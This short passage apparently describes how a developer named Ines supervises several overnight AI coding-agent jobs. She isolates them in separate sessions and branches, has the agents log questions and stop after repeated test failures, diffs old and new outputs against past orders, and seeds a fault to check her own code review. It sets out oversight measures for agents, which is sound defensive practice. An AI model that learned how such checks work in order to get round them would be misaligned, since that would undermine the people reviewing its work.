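Each job gets its own session and branch. If one session falls back to manual approval, the others can continue, and if she has to stop one, its half-finished changes won't affect the rest. Auto mode nudges the agent not to stop for clarifying questions, so she instructs it to write down any question about file formats and leave that part of the job unfinished. If the same test fails three times, the agent must save its work, note what it tried and end the session, because further errors are then more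 likely.

At 7 a.m., a script runs the old and new versions of every finished job on a year of past orders, including the night when the clocks went back, and lists the differences. Ines answers the agent's questions and looks into each difference. She then has an hour to read code, which is enough to check five functions properly at about 11 minutes each, so she picks the ones that handle refunds and supplier payments.

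A colleague has planted one fault in those five functions and will remove it after the review. If Ines misses it, she should have the colleague review the payment code too before she puts any of the jobs on the live server, even though one miss is too little evidence to estimate her catch rate.
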